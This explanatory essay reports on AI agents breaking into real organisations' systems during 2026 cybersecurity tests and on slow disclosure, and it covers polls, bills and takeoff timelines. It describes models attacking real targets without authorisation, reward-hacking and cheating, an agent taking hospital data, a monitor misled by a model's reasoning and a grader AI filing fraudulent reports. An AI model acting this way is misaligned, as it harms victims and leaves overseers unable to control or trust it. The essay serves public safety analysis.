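Two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching records of its own cybersecurity tests. Within a day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

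In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised its target was real.

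Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the records, changed the evidence they saw and examined their internal activity. They concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

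So Anthropic's public interpretation of the warning was wrong for six weeks, even though the company had full access to the models and their written reasoning. A government or a rival company would have had much less information. The investigation also found a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic responded by adding tests for these behaviours, monitoring its models more thoroughly and setting stricter requirements for outside testing partners.

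| Case | When it happened | When the developer identified it | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From 10 July | 20 July | Public, 21 July | 11 days, or about 8 weeks from the first signs |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | Agency told, 10 September | 83 days |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | Public, 30 July | Up to 3 or 4 months |
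| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | Public, 9 September | About 8 months |

A three-month delay uses up a quarter of a one-year takeoff but a sixteenth of a four-year one. An eight-month delay uses up two thirds of the one-year takeoff and a sixth of the four-year one. Unless developers respond faster, most of what they learn in a fast takeoff will come too late to use.

Including these cases, OpenAI had published 19 incidents by 16 October, most of which happened in May or June and came to light months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. Its staff also knew that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report cited in Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after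 Hugging Face breach*.

Since then OpenAI has adopted a framework that lets any employee propose a case for publication, but technical staff decide what to publish, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. METR has counted 44 incidents across the major developers and wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face intrusion, but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the signs OpenAI's staff had noticed in May.

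### Public opinion and the law

Many people outside the companies are worried. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Neither figure measures how many people changed their minds because of the summer's intrusions.

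Martin reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause in AI development and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind echoed him. Other executives said no slowdown was needed. In 2022 a commenter on Soares's essay reported a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That estimate now looks too low, though all four men had spoken about the dangers of AI long before 2026.

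American law has not changed much. As of 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
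- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.

Approval before release would not have been enough to stop the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for it. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of hearing about the signs in May. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a similar gap in another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to report only certain serious events outside structured testing, but the intrusion began during a test. The sponsors named the intrusion as an example when they introduced the bill on 23 July, but the draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had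 disclosed the intrusion, so it was not written in response.

Other countries have mostly announced plans. Australia set up a taskforce, and its government intends to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. According to the news outlet ifeng, China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life.

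Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which could speed up disclosure, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

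### Do fixes carry over to stronger models?

Some direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which built a simulation resembling one of the intrusions and gave several models a task they could complete only by doing things the company had not authorised. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, which suggests that deliberate work produced some of the improvement.

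If every new generation cut the rate by the same proportion, it would fall from 30% to 11%, then 4%, 1.6% and 0.6%. With a new generation every six months, getting below 1% would take two years, which fits within a four-year takeoff but not a one-year takeoff.

This projection could easily be too hopeful. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, so a better result from the next model was likely anyway. The later models took harmful actions only after stating that the situation was simulated, which it was, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one. Anthropic had reported milder versions of the same faults in earlier models, but its usual pre-release checks gave no warning of how serious they were in Mythos 5.

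Cheating by AI systems has lasted even longer. A decade ago, researchers described a game-playing AI that kept collecting the same rewards instead of finishing a boat race. The models that broke into Hugging Face were also pursuing a high score in a way their makers didn't intend. OpenAI has put a lot of work into finding and blocking such tricks, but they have become more complex as models have improved.

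An undetected failure can also make the next system worse, because a model learns to repeat a break-in when its grader rewards it. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model in the intrusion had rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run. In another case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, and the AI that graded its work didn't consistently mark this as wrong, according to Forlini.

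### AI as a safety worker

AI is already useful for detection. To look for further intrusions, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. One person working full time would have needed about 77 years to read those at a minute each. OpenAI examined billions of training and test runs in the review that uncovered the Medicare breach. It expects its models to do most of its security work soon.

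But AI reviewers make mistakes that could be serious. Anthropic's earlier AI-assisted search missed the set of records containing the January intrusion. One of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. On 6 October, an AI that OpenAI used as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings.

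These examples support part of Christiano's expectation that AI will speed up safety work before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. But they mostly involve searching and checking, and don't show that AI can invent alignment methods that will work on much stronger systems.

### Quick, but perhaps not quick enough

These responses were fast by the standards of older technologies. The first federal safety standards for American cars took effect in 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T. In 2026 OpenAI paused training within weeks of an intrusion that killed nobody, and its disclosure led Anthropic to find cases of its own within three days. But some earlier responses were faster in important ways. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a treaty requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents, and there is still no comparable agreement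 for AI.

Companies may be able to keep up with a four-year doubling in world output while legislators fall behind. Suppose the doubling begins in January 2027 and Congress passes the SAFE AI Act at the end of that year. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, in mid-2029, when the world economy would be about 54% larger and only 18 months of the doubling would remain. If the doubling took one year instead, it would end about 18 months before those measures took effect.

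If people are going to use their warning time, delays should get shorter over the next two years. Developers would disclose serious failures within days, before outsiders found them. Stronger models would commit fewer of the same failures, both in simulations and in real use. At least one major government would also enforce a binding rule against a company that wanted to go ahead.

Soares's view would gain support if a model that had passed the new tests caused a worse incident by cheating or acting recklessly, or if companies shortened their pauses as competition increased. It would also gain support if public concern stayed high while the bills made no progress.

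A drop in reported incidents would not necessarily mean that models had become safer, because developers might be catching a smaller share of failures. If reports fell from 20 in one year to 10 in the next, developers may have caught half of all failures in both years while the total fell from 40 to 20. The total may also have stayed at 40 while the share they caught fell from half to a quarter. Outside auditors could help distinguish these cases by planting known failures in the records and counting how many each company finds.
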